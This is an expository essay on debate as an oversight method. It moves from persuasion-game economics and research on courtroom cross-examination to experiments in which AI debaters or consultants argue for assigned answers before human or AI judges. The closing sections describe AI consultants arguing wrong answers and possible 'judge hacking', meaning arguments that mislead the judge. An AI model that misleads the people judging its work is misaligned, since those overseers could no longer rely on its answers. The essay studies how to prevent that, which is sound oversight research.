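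*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product and earns more when he sells more. He can report or conceal each fact but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising.

Suppose each seller of a used car has an inspector's certificate grading the car from 1 to 10. All grades are equally likely, each point is worth £1,000, and buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth. If no seller showed his certificate, buyers would pay £5,500, so a seller with a grade of 6 or more would show his. Buyers would then realise that a silent seller has a grade between 1 and 5 and pay him only £3,000, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. Buyers would then pay a silent seller only £2,000, so sellers with a 3 would also show theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers with a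 1 have any reason to keep quiet, and buyers can infer their grade from their silence.

Milgrom's proof doesn't need these steps. A seller can always show everything, so he never makes a report that leads the buyer to underestimate his car. A buyer who interprets reports correctly is right on average, so he could overestimate some cars only if he underestimated others. He therefore never overestimates a car either.

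Vague statements do not help the seller. If he says the grade is "at least 4", the buyer should assume it is 4, because a seller with a 5 would have said "at least 5".

Sellers disclose fully only if the buyer knows they have a certificate. Suppose that half of all sellers have no certificate and cannot prove that they lack one. Buyers will then pay a silent seller about £4,640, so sellers with grades from 1 to 4 can stay silent and pass as sellers without certificates. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, where full truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows.

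The buyer must also have time to look at everything. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only three of ten test results, the seller may report the three best. The buyer should then assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three.

### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a listener may not need competition if he is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want. For other listeners, competition is not generally enough, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that the unsophisticated listener in this model learns only what somebody shows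 him.

Suppose such a listener has to set the price of the car in a dispute between the seller and the buyer, who both have copies of the certificate. Unless he sees it, he will assume the car is average and set the price at £5,500. If the grade is 8, the seller shows him the certificate, and if it is 3, the buyer does. Any wrong price is either too high or too low, so either the buyer or the seller always gains by correcting it, and the listener never has to work out why somebody is silent.

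This works only if the buyer and seller want opposite things, the listener can verify the evidence, and whoever would gain from showing the evidence has it. If only the seller had the certificate, he would hide a grade of 3, and the naive listener would set the price £2,500 too high. A sceptical listener who knew about the certificate could get the seller to show it without the buyer's help.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, extend the model to speakers who also choose what to investigate. Their results depend on each speaker being able to add to the information that others reveal but not take any away. They prove that adding speakers, stopping them from colluding or making their interests less alike never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative.

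A criminal trial shows why direct opposition is effective. One side always wants more evidence until the jurors are certain. Suppose that jurors convict if they are at least 90 percent sure of guilt, and they are now 60 percent sure. They would acquit, so the prosecutor wants more evidence. If the whole truth came out, there is a 60 percent chance that they would convict. If they were instead 95 percent sure, they would convict, so the defence would want more evidence. The whole truth would then have a 5 percent chance of leading to an acquittal.

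Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that most zero-sum preferences lead to full revelation. Roughly, the exceptions are speakers whose payoff rises in exact proportion to the listener's belief. On average, further evidence neither helps nor hurts them, so neither side has a reason to produce it. But Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that investigation is free and that every speaker can investigate anything, whereas a real defendant may be unable to afford the evidence that would acquit him.

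### Paying people to take sides

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider how to motivate people to look for evidence when looking takes effort. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues restate it, a decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. Looking for evidence for A or for B takes an investigator effort worth *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The decision-maker keeps the status quo if there is no evidence, or if there is evidence for both sides, which cancels out. She cannot write a contract that depends on effort or evidence, so she has to base pay on the decision.

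Suppose that she hires two advocates and pays each a bonus *w* if his side wins. An advocate wins if he finds evidence and his rival does not, which has a probability of *x*(1 − *x*). He will look for evidence if

*x*(1 − *x*) × *w* ≥ *K*

Now suppose that she hires one neutral investigator and pays him *w* if she chooses either A or B. If he looks on one side only, he earns the bonus with probability *x*. If he looks on both, he earns it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), but he has to spend another *K*. He will look on both sides only if

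*x*(1 − 2*x*) × *w* ≥ *K*

Suppose *K* is £1,000 and *x* is 40 percent. Each advocate needs a bonus of about £4,170 and earns it 24 percent of the time, so the two together cost £2,000 on average. The neutral investigator needs a bonus of £12,500 and earns it 48 percent of the time, so he costs £6,000 on average. If *x* is 50 percent or more, no bonus will make him search both sides, because the second search is at least as likely to lose him the bonus as to win it.

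These figures make the neutral investigator look better than he should, because they assume that he plans both searches in advance. If he could stop after finding evidence for A, he would, since evidence for B could only cost him money.

Advocates who search at the same time can also lose motivation. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods and point out that once one advocate has found evidence, the other can no longer win outright and may give up. To keep her working, the decision-maker must also reward her for preserving the status quo, which sometimes means paying her when she has made no effort. If the advocates search one after the other, the second one's bonus can depend on what the first has found. Searching in turn is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

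Partisans may also hide what they find. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but has a different opinion about the facts. The more her opinion differs from the decision-maker's, the harder she looks for evidence and the less of it she reveals.

### Who should have to prove the case

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates for herself with one who hears the two parties. Shin finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because an arbitrator who hears the parties can decide which of them bears the burden of proof.

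Suppose a builder and a homeowner dispute whether some work was sound, and each is equally likely to be right. If the work was sound, the builder has a 90 percent chance of having proof, such as photographs. If it was faulty, the homeowner has only a 20 percent chance of having proof, because the fault is behind the plaster. The arbitrator should decide against the builder unless he proves the work was sound. She will then be right 90 percent of the time when the work was sound and every time when it was faulty, or 95 percent of the time overall.

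An investigator who discovers the truth 55 percent of the time, the average of 90 and 20, and otherwise guesses will be right only 77.5 percent of the time. When she finds nothing, she has no evidence for either side, whereas the builder's silence is strong evidence against him. In this simplified case, the advantage comes entirely from the gap between the parties' chances of having proof. If each had a 55 percent chance, the two procedures would be equally accurate.

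A sceptical arbitrator can sometimes learn more from two speakers on the same side than from two rivals. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a result by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee: when a listener is unsure whether speakers are informed, she may do best if they share the same extreme preference. Suppose two people are on the builder's side and, if the work was sound, each has an independent 90 percent chance of having proof of it. At least one of them will then have proof of sound work 99 percent of the time, so the arbitrator will be right 99.5 percent of the time overall. With one such speaker on each side, she would be right 95 percent of the time.

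### Five facts and two arguments

Debaters often don't have time to show everything. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) work out the best rules for a very short debate. Five facts each favour either Alice or Bob, which gives 32 possible cases. The listener wants to decide for whoever has at least three facts. Alice and Bob know all five, but the listener can see only two, and each speaker can show only facts in their own favour.

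| Procedure | A best rule | Wrong cases out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone shows two facts. | Alice wins if both are among facts 1, 2 and 3, or if they are facts 4 and 5. | 4 |
| Alice and Bob each show one fact at the same time. | With the facts arranged in a circle, Bob wins if his fact is next to Alice's. | 5 |
| Alice shows one fact, then Bob shows one. | Bob wins if his fact counts as an answer to Alice's. | 3 |

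If Alice speaks alone and can win by showing any two facts, she wins when she should lose in all ten cases where she has exactly two. The better rule divides the facts into two groups and requires her to show two from the same group. If she has three facts, at least two must be in the same group, so she never loses when she should win. She wins when she should lose only in the four cases where she has exactly two facts and both are in the same group.

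When both sides speak at once, there are ten cases in which each has to guess what the other will show. In those cases, the wrong side wins half the time, which counts as five errors.

When they speak in turn, these replies count as answers:

| Alice shows | Bob must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If any reply counted, Bob would need only one fact to win, and Alice would lose 15 cases that she should win. When only certain replies count, the listener can learn from Bob's failure to answer. If Alice shows fact 2 and Bob can show neither fact 3 nor fact 5, then facts 3 and 5 must both favour Alice. The listener now knows that three facts favour her, although she has shown only one.

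The rule still fails in three cases. Alice wins wrongly if she has only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and she loses wrongly if she has facts 1, 3 and 5. The rule is also odd in that neither fact 1 nor fact 3 answers the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule has such a pair.

People seem to follow a similar logic. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had shown a decline in Bangkok, and they could reply with an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels. A speaker who answers Bangkok with Brussels seems to admit that Manila would not have supported the claim.

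But this instinct does not produce a very good rule. If a Far Eastern city must answer a Far Eastern one, and a city from elsewhere must answer one from elsewhere, the listener is wrong in seven cases. She would be wrong in only four under the one-speaker rule of hearing only Alice and requiring two cities from the same group. A second speaker therefore helps only if the listener uses his replies well.

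### When the results fail

All these models assume that evidence is genuine. If the parties can falsify it at a cost, hearing both sides may encourage both to spend money on exaggeration. Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* examines when a neutral inquiry is better. Evidence that people can forge may still be useful if forging it costs more than obtaining it honestly. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* argues that unforgeable evidence is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system that aims to influence behaviour, though such a system does not need to find the truth directly.

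Unequal resources can bias a court's decision even if nobody forges evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that uses the most favourable evidence from each side with one that uses the average of a neutral sample, and finds that neither is always better. Suppose that experts' estimates of some damage are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, around a true value of £50,000. If each side consults four experts and presents the most helpful estimate, the claimant's will average £80,000 and the defendant's £20,000, and a court that splits the difference will be right on average. If the claimant can afford 19 experts and the defendant still consults four, her best estimate will average £95,000, and the court will award £7,500 too much on average. The court could correct for this if it knew how many experts she had consulted.

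In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they conclude that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because it lets the state control all spending on investigation, which would otherwise depend on each party's wealth.

Rivals may also want to hide the same fact. Two dealers who sell the same model of car compete for customers, but both lose if customers learn that its brakes are faulty. Adding a third dealer who sells that model would not help a naive buyer, but adding one who sells a different model would, because that dealer has a reason to reveal the fault.

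Finally, speakers may have only words to offer, which economists call cheap talk. In Glazer and Rubinstein's debate, the facts affect the outcome because Alice cannot show a fact she does not have. If she could claim any fact and nobody could check, her moves and aims, and Bob's, would be the same in all 32 cases. With perfect play, her chance of winning would be the same whether she was right or wrong.

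Cheap talk can be more informative if the speakers' aims depend on the facts, as when two ministers each want a budget slightly above or below the right figure. The thesis *Strategic Communication Games* finds that, in one group of models with such aims, full revelation is possible if and only if the speakers' biases are opposed.

Checking a single fact can also be enough to settle a debate correctly. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which Alice names three facts that she claims, without proof, favour her, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them favours him. If three facts do favour Alice, she can safely name them. If fewer do, any three she names will include at least one that favours Bob. The listener therefore always reaches the right decision and never has to check more than one fact, provided Bob knows which of Alice's claims is false.

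## Cross-examination and rival advocates in court

Much of the evidence in a trial comes from witnesses, who may lie, forget or have seen badly. Courts in the English-speaking world test this evidence mainly by cross-examination. The side that calls a witness questions her first (direct examination), and then the other side's lawyer questions her in front of the judge or jury. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In the same passage he admitted that lawyers often abused it, and that in some ways it might have taken the place of medieval torture.

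His phrase still influences courts. According to the law professor Jules Epstein, judges at every level treat cross-examination as a necessary and sufficient answer to many kinds of doubtful evidence. In *Watkins v. Sowders*, for example, the US Supreme Court relied on it to expose mistaken identifications.

### How a lawyer cross-examines

According to *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, a lawyer in cross-examination tries to get the witness to agree to facts that help his side, and to discredit the evidence that hurts it or the person who gave it. Suppose a woman testifies that she saw the defendant run out of a shop. The defendant's lawyer may ask how dark it was, to suggest that she could not have seen his face, or how long she waited before going to the police, to cast doubt on her memory. If the defendant once fired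 her, the lawyer will ask about that too, because it gives her a motive to lie.

Most of a cross-examiner's questions will be leading questions, which suggest their own answer, such as "It was dark, wasn't it?" Handbooks for lawyers warn against open questions such as "What happened next?", because the witness might say something damaging. As in the Greek game, the questioner puts forward nearly every statement and the answerer says yes or no. But unlike most witnesses, Aristotle's answerers had trained for the contest and knew how to object to an ambiguous question or to two questions asked as one.

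A lawyer can also confront the witness with something she said earlier. Suppose she told the police that she never saw the man's face. The lawyer first has her repeat that she is sure it was the defendant. He then gets her to agree that she spoke to the police within an hour, when her memory was fresh, and that she tried to be accurate. He reads out her statement only after she has agreed to this. Like an elenchus, this shows that she cannot be right both times. The lawyer has also given the jury a reason to prefer the earlier account, while Socrates often gave no such reason to accept the premises he used.

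### Children who change their answers

Many lawyers believe that a truthful witness has nothing to fear from such questions. In 2003 Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne tested this on five- and six-year-olds. They took the children on a surprise trip to a police station and later misled half of them about some of what had happened. Six weeks after the trip, an interviewer asked each child to describe it and to answer four yes-or-no questions. Eight months later each child watched a recording of that interview, and an interviewer then tried to talk the child out of all four answers, right or wrong. If a child had said that she tried on handcuffs, the interviewer asked whether they were heavy, then told her that he didn't believe her and that somebody must have told her to say it. Zajac and Hayne took most of these challenges from court transcripts.

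Eighty-five percent of the children changed at least one answer, and 33 percent changed all of them. They changed right answers as readily as wrong ones, and ended up about as accurate as if they had guessed. This was true even of children who had made no mistakes in the first interview. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds in 2006, the older children changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43 percent of their right answers.

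Forgetting explains little of this. In one of the later experiments that Zajac and colleagues review, cross-examination reduced children's accuracy as much after one to three days as after eight months. In another, accuracy also fell among children who were asked the original questions a second time, but it fell several times as much among those who were cross-examined. When children were asked the original questions again a week after cross-examination, they were as accurate as they had been at the start, so the lawyer's style of questioning had changed what they were willing to say more than what they remembered.

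These interviewers followed a script, which a real lawyer would not do. In *Cross examination of difficult witnesses*, a talk published by the Federal Court of Australia, Justice Owens tells lawyers that copying someone else's success may not work, because each cross-examination presents circumstances that no cross-examiner has met before. For *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, Henry, Crane and colleagues (2021) therefore recruited six experienced barristers and let them choose their own questions.

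The witnesses were 176 children aged 7 to 12. About eleven months earlier, they had watched two men give a talk about Victorian schools, during which one man took the other's phone or keys. The barristers each worked from a defence statement containing seven false points, and they could challenge a child up to four times on each point. Ninety-four percent of the children accepted at least one false point, and five accepted all seven.

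Witnesses in real trials also change their evidence. In transcripts of sexual abuse trials, 75 percent of complainants aged 5 to 13 changed at least one part of their account under cross-examination, and a later comparison found that adults made just as many changes as children. But researchers can't tell from a transcript whether a change was a correction or a new mistake, so they stage events of their own.

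### Adults, and when questioning pays

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed adults a film of a crime. Half then discussed it with another participant and heard some false details. Four weeks later, everyone was cross-examined by a trainee barrister who knew which four points would help the client if the witness changed them. Under cross-examination, 73 percent of the witnesses changed at least one of these points, none changed all four, and accuracy fell by 26 percent. Witnesses in both groups changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

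In a later online experiment, 151 adults answered twenty questions about a theft. Three to five days later, they faced mostly courtroom-style questions about the same details. They changed 53 percent of their wrong answers and 32 percent of their right ones, so the questions did pick out errors to some extent. But because about 77 percent of the first answers had been right, the witnesses changed more answers from right to wrong (724) than from wrong to right (369), and their accuracy fell to about 65 percent.

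The general condition is simple. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *w* the share of wrong answers that the witness corrects, and *r* the share of right answers that she spoils. Questioning makes her more accurate only if

(1 − *p*) × *w* > *p* × *r*

With the figures above, cross-examination improves accuracy only if *p* is below about 62 percent. A witness who was right half the time would improve to about 61 percent if she changed her answers at the same rates. For the youngest children in the 2003 experiment, who changed right and wrong answers equally often, *p* would have to be below 50 percent. The same questions can therefore improve a poor witness's accuracy and reduce a good one's, and the lawyer may not know which kind of witness he is questioning.

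Some of the adults' errors came from the wording of the questions. A person who remembers blue lockers may answer "yes" to "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", although the researchers counted "no" as correct. Questions containing "not" took longer to answer and produced more mistakes. People answered them much more accurately when they added a few words of explanation, so many had probably remembered the detail but misunderstood the question. A juror who heard only the "yes" would be misled about what the witness saw. Surprisingly, leading questions did no harm in this experiment. In a second experiment, with 352 adults, people answered leading questions more accurately than simple ones, even though the leading questions always suggested a wrong answer. This is possibly because the witnesses had already given their own account, which strengthened their memories.

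### Helping witnesses without protecting mistakes

In England and Wales, a registered intermediary may help a child witness by assessing how well the child communicates and advising the lawyers on how to word their questions. Henry and colleagues gave 33 of the children in their study an intermediary. They scored resistance to each false point from 0, for giving way at the first challenge, to 2, for never giving way. After adjusting for age, memory and other factors, they found that children with an intermediary scored 0.63 points higher than children who had had a standard interview. Barristers added tags such as "didn't he?" to 4 percent of their questions when an intermediary was present, compared with 19 to 28 percent when one was not.

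However, Henry and colleagues scored only the children's responses to the false points. A child who rejected everything the barrister suggested would have got full marks, so the scores do not measure whether a child with an intermediary would still accept a correction when she was wrong.

The evidence for practice sessions is better. In an experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, children aged 5 to 10 spent about twenty minutes answering cross-examination questions on an unrelated topic and getting feedback. When an interviewer later cross-examined them about a staged event, they gave up a smaller share of their right answers than other children did, but not a smaller share of their wrong ones. The benefit fades with time, and warning children that the questions will be difficult does not seem to be enough.

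Preparing adult witnesses for cross-examination can backfire. In 1981 Gary Wells and colleagues staged a theft and asked witnesses to pick out the thief from photographs. They told some witnesses to rehearse their answers because the defence would try to discredit them. Among witnesses who had picked the wrong person, those who rehearsed became more confident than those who did not. Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses, so such preparation may make an honest mistake harder to detect.

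### What jurors learn from it

Cross-examination could make a witness less accurate and still help the jury, if jurors can tell from her manner or explanations when to believe her. In 1988 John Turtle and Gary Wells found that children and adults who had watched a film of an abduction were less accurate under cross-examination than under direct examination. Yet mock jurors who watched recordings of the child witnesses found the cross-examination more useful for working out what had happened. In a 1979 experiment by Wells and colleagues, a cross-examination full of short questions and traps helped people distinguish accurate from mistaken eyewitnesses better than a gentle one with open questions.

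Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested cross-examination in a harder case, where a witness has been told that she picked the right person. Police sometimes tell witnesses this, and it makes them more confident whether or not they are right. In the experiment, 128 students watched a man switch bags at an airport and then tried to pick him out of a set of photographs. For half of the students, the set did not include him, so anyone they chose was wrong. An experimenter told half of the witnesses, "Good job! You got the guy." All the witnesses then gave evidence on video and answered a cross-examiner, who asked whether anyone had commented on their choice and whether the comment had influenced them.

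The cross-examiner got what he wanted. Every witness who had heard the comment reported it, and 92 percent eventually conceded that it might have affected their evidence. Another 128 people then judged the recordings, half of them seeing only the direct examination. For witnesses who had heard the comment, the results were:

| What the evaluators saw | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
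|---|---|---|
| Direct examination only | 64% | 53% |
| Direct and cross-examination | 72% | 61% |

The gap is 11 percentage points in both rows. Seeing the cross-examination did not help, perhaps because the evaluators did not know how much such a comment distorts a witness's confidence. A concession is useful to a judge only if the judge knows how much weight to give it. When witnesses had heard no comment, evaluators judged them fairly well, believing 70 percent of the accurate witnesses and 33 percent of the mistaken ones.

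Jurors may at least make allowances for unfair questions. In a 2012 study by Zajac and Hayne, mock jurors read or heard about a child who withdrew an allegation of abuse. They convicted significantly less often if she had withdrawn it after questions suited to her age, but not if she had done so under confusing pressure.

### Liars and well-prepared lawyers

Defenders of cross-examination can object that nearly all the witnesses in these experiments were honest. Lebensfeld and Smalarz agree that Wigmore had in mind cross-examination's power to separate liars from truthful witnesses. An honest but mistaken witness has no invented story to keep straight, so there may be no contradiction to find.

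In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey coached some children to report a misdeed that had not happened and others to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. Cross-examination was then more effective than repeating the original questions at getting them to tell the truth. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations and made children less accurate about neutral events.

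This supports half of Wigmore's claim. Whether a retraction helps the jury depends on how much more often liars retract than honest witnesses do, and on what share of witnesses are lying. Suppose that 80 percent of liars and 40 percent of honest witnesses retract under pressure, and that one witness in ten is lying. Among 100 witnesses, 8 liars and 36 honest people will retract, so only about 18 percent of those who retract were lying. If half of all witnesses were liars, the figure would be 67 percent.

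Another reply is that real lawyers prepare for each witness. They can read her earlier statements and look for documents that contradict her, whereas the experimenters mostly pressed every point whether or not it was true. This is a fair criticism of the scripted studies, but the barristers in Henry and colleagues' experiment did prepare. They were defending a false statement, so they used their skill against the truth. In another small experiment, trial lawyers questioned 12 young children whom earlier interviewers had led to believe false things about an event. Many of the children became accurate, though the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

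Preparation also requires the lawyer to understand the subject. LSU Law Center's *Cross-Examination* points out that the theory assumes lawyers know enough about technical evidence to recognise the truth when it appears. A lawyer who questions an engineer about a collapsed bridge, like Aristotle's examiner, may not know which answers an expert would have to give.

### Two advocates or one investigator

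Cross-examination is part of an adversarial system, in which each side finds and presents its own evidence. In an inquisitorial system, which is more common in continental Europe, a judge or other official does more of the investigating and questioning. The previous section explained how economists have modelled the incentives. Psychologists and economists have also compared the two procedures in the laboratory.

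*Procedural Justice* (1975), by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, reports the best-known experiments. In one, students judged a case about a fight after reading other cases that led some of them to expect the defendant to be in the wrong. This expectation influenced their verdicts less when two opposing speakers presented the evidence than when one neutral speaker presented all of it. In another, law students acted as lawyers and could buy facts about a case. When the first facts went against their client, partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones. The judge therefore received more evidence for the weaker side, which made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was.

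The first result supports using rival advocates when the judge starts with a prejudice. The second is a reason for caution when one side is plainly right. Participants generally thought the adversarial procedure was fairer, but Thibaut and Walker did not treat this as evidence that it was more accurate. In 1978 they concluded that a neutral decision-maker should control the process when the aim is to find the truth, and that the parties should control it when the aim is a fair division between conflicting interests.

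Block and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, found that the inquisitorial procedure exposed more hidden facts when only one party knew the damaging fact, while the adversarial procedure exposed more when the opponent also had some information about it. An opponent with a clue knows what to ask, but without one he may do no better than a stranger. For example, if a builder has hidden a fault behind the plaster, a homeowner who has noticed a damp patch can press him about that wall.

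Courts also rely on rivalry between expert witnesses. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins had people answer mathematics problems after hearing from two experts who knew the answers but could gain by misleading them. Hearing competing experts alone did not enable people who were weak at mathematics to choose as well as those who were strong. When the experts faced a penalty for lying, or a chance that someone would check their statements, the weaker group improved enough to close the gap. Competition between advocates thus seems to work best when something else discourages false statements.

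### Rules that protect the jury

Evidence law tries to keep some misleading material from the jury, including hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. If a man testifies that his neighbour saw the defendant leave the shop, the defence can question the man but not the neighbour. Courts therefore generally exclude such evidence, with many exceptions. Wigmore defended the principle that, apart from special exceptions, no statement should count as testimony until it had been tested by cross-examination. If cross-examination is less reliable than he thought, this argument for excluding hearsay is weaker, although jurors might still give too much weight to a witness they never see.

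Other rules concern evidence that is true but likely to mislead. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, courts usually admit relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes any fact that matters to the case more or less probable. But Rule 403 lets the judge exclude it if its value is "substantially outweighed" by dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time. For example, a gruesome photograph may add little to what both sides already accept about a death, yet make jurors want to punish someone.

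Jurors who reasoned perfectly would not need Rule 403, because they would give the photograph its proper weight. The rule is based on the assumption that jurors make predictable mistakes and that a trained judge, who sees the evidence first, can foresee them. Some other rules have aims largely unrelated to accuracy. Courts protect a client's private conversations with his lawyer, even though they may contain the truth about the case, so that people can speak freely to their lawyers.

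AI debate could use similar protection against judge hacking. Developers could train debaters not to use kinds of argument that tend to mislead people, or a mediator could remove such arguments before the human judge reads them. Courts are a natural model because they have long experience with high-stakes debates decided by people. But the people who wrote the court rules may have been wrong about what misleads jurors, just as lawyers trusted cross-examination for generations before anyone measured its effects. A mediator would also find it difficult to recognise misleading arguments from debaters who know much more than he does. Developers can test a proposed rule more easily than courts can, by running debates with and without it on questions with known answers and comparing the verdicts.

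## Experiments with AI debaters and their judges

Most experiments on AI debate use language models not trained to debate. Researchers choose questions with known answers, tell two copies of a model to defend different answers, and show the exchange to a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Because the debaters don't learn from the verdict, these experiments can measure how much a debate helps a judge, but not how debaters would behave after long training to win.

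A typical debate has two possible answers and three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, having read each other's earlier arguments. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer and the judge can normally ask it questions. Half of the consultants defend the right answer and half a wrong one, so a judge who believed them all would be right half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this even split as a worst case, in which people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Many researchers also measure how well judges do without help, which is often a harder baseline to beat than consultancy.

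### Hidden texts

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two turns of debate between people significantly improved judges' accuracy on difficult reading-comprehension questions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not see the text. With human debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy. Mistakes by the honest debater caused 46 percent of the judges' errors in debate, and more skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes. In consultancy, 52 percent of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the evidence, which a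 more skilled consultant would do better.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI debaters that could read a science-fiction story hidden from the judge. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent unaided. The figures for AI judges were 76, 54 and 48 percent. When the researchers made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Kenton and colleagues then tried nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly improved on the judges' unaided answers only when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, and even then it did not help the weakest judge.

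Hiding the text matters because the judge can then get passages from it only through the debaters. Khan and colleagues' software checked each quotation against the story and told the judge which ones were genuine. The quotations therefore worked like the certificates in a persuasion game, and an honest debater had a reason to quote the passage that a dishonest one had left out. AI judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Much of the benefit seems to have come from showing the judge the right passages. A judge who can read the whole text needs this less, and in Kenton and colleagues' experiments every AI judge did best by reading the article and ignoring the debaters.

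### People who already have an opinion

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate without hiding a text from the judges, on subjects that most people know little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 participants each judged one exchange. About half began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed, which made them likely to choose the false statement.

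Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The people who saw debates happened to start about ten points below those who saw consultants, so they had more room to improve. The gap of about nine points between the final figures is therefore a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the difference between the two changes.

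The researchers also tested whether people had learned about the subject or only which statement to pick. They showed another group a debate on one statement and then asked them about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, and the latter was not significantly better than guessing. The sample was too small to determine whether debate also helps people judge other statements on the same topic.

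When people rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher after a debate, 75 percent of their judgements were right, compared with 61 percent of all judgements. People were that confident in only about 28 percent of their judgements, so relying on confidence helps only if someone can set the other cases aside.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. Either group could get such claims wrong, since someone who believes in masks may be reluctant to believe that one kind works poorly. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

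The results for consultancy show how the losses arose:

| The consultant's position | Judges who were right at first | Judges who were wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% stayed right | 75% became right |
| Wrong | 49% stayed right | 19% became right |

Consultants with the right answer persuaded 75 percent of the judges who disagreed with them, compared with 51 percent for consultants with a wrong answer. But most judges were right to begin with, so consultants with wrong answers had more people to mislead. Cross-examination made adult eyewitnesses less accurate for the same reason.

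Debate mainly protected answers that were already right. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6 percent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. Debate corrected 33 percent of the wrong answers that judges had given with high confidence and consultancy corrected 42 percent, though this difference was not statistically significant. The sceptics also did a little better with debate than with consultancy (69.0 against 64.3 percent), but this difference could easily have been chance.

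### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested putting debates to a majority vote of several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested this by combining its participants' verdicts into group votes. Simple majorities were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result in the study.

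The arithmetic of voting helps to explain this. If three people each have a probability *p* of being right and judge independently, their majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Single judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. A majority vote would be right 37 percent of the time before the debate and 61 percent afterwards. Voting exaggerates the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong, so it is worth using only once they are better than chance.

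Discussion added nothing to this. In groups that talked the debate over, accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

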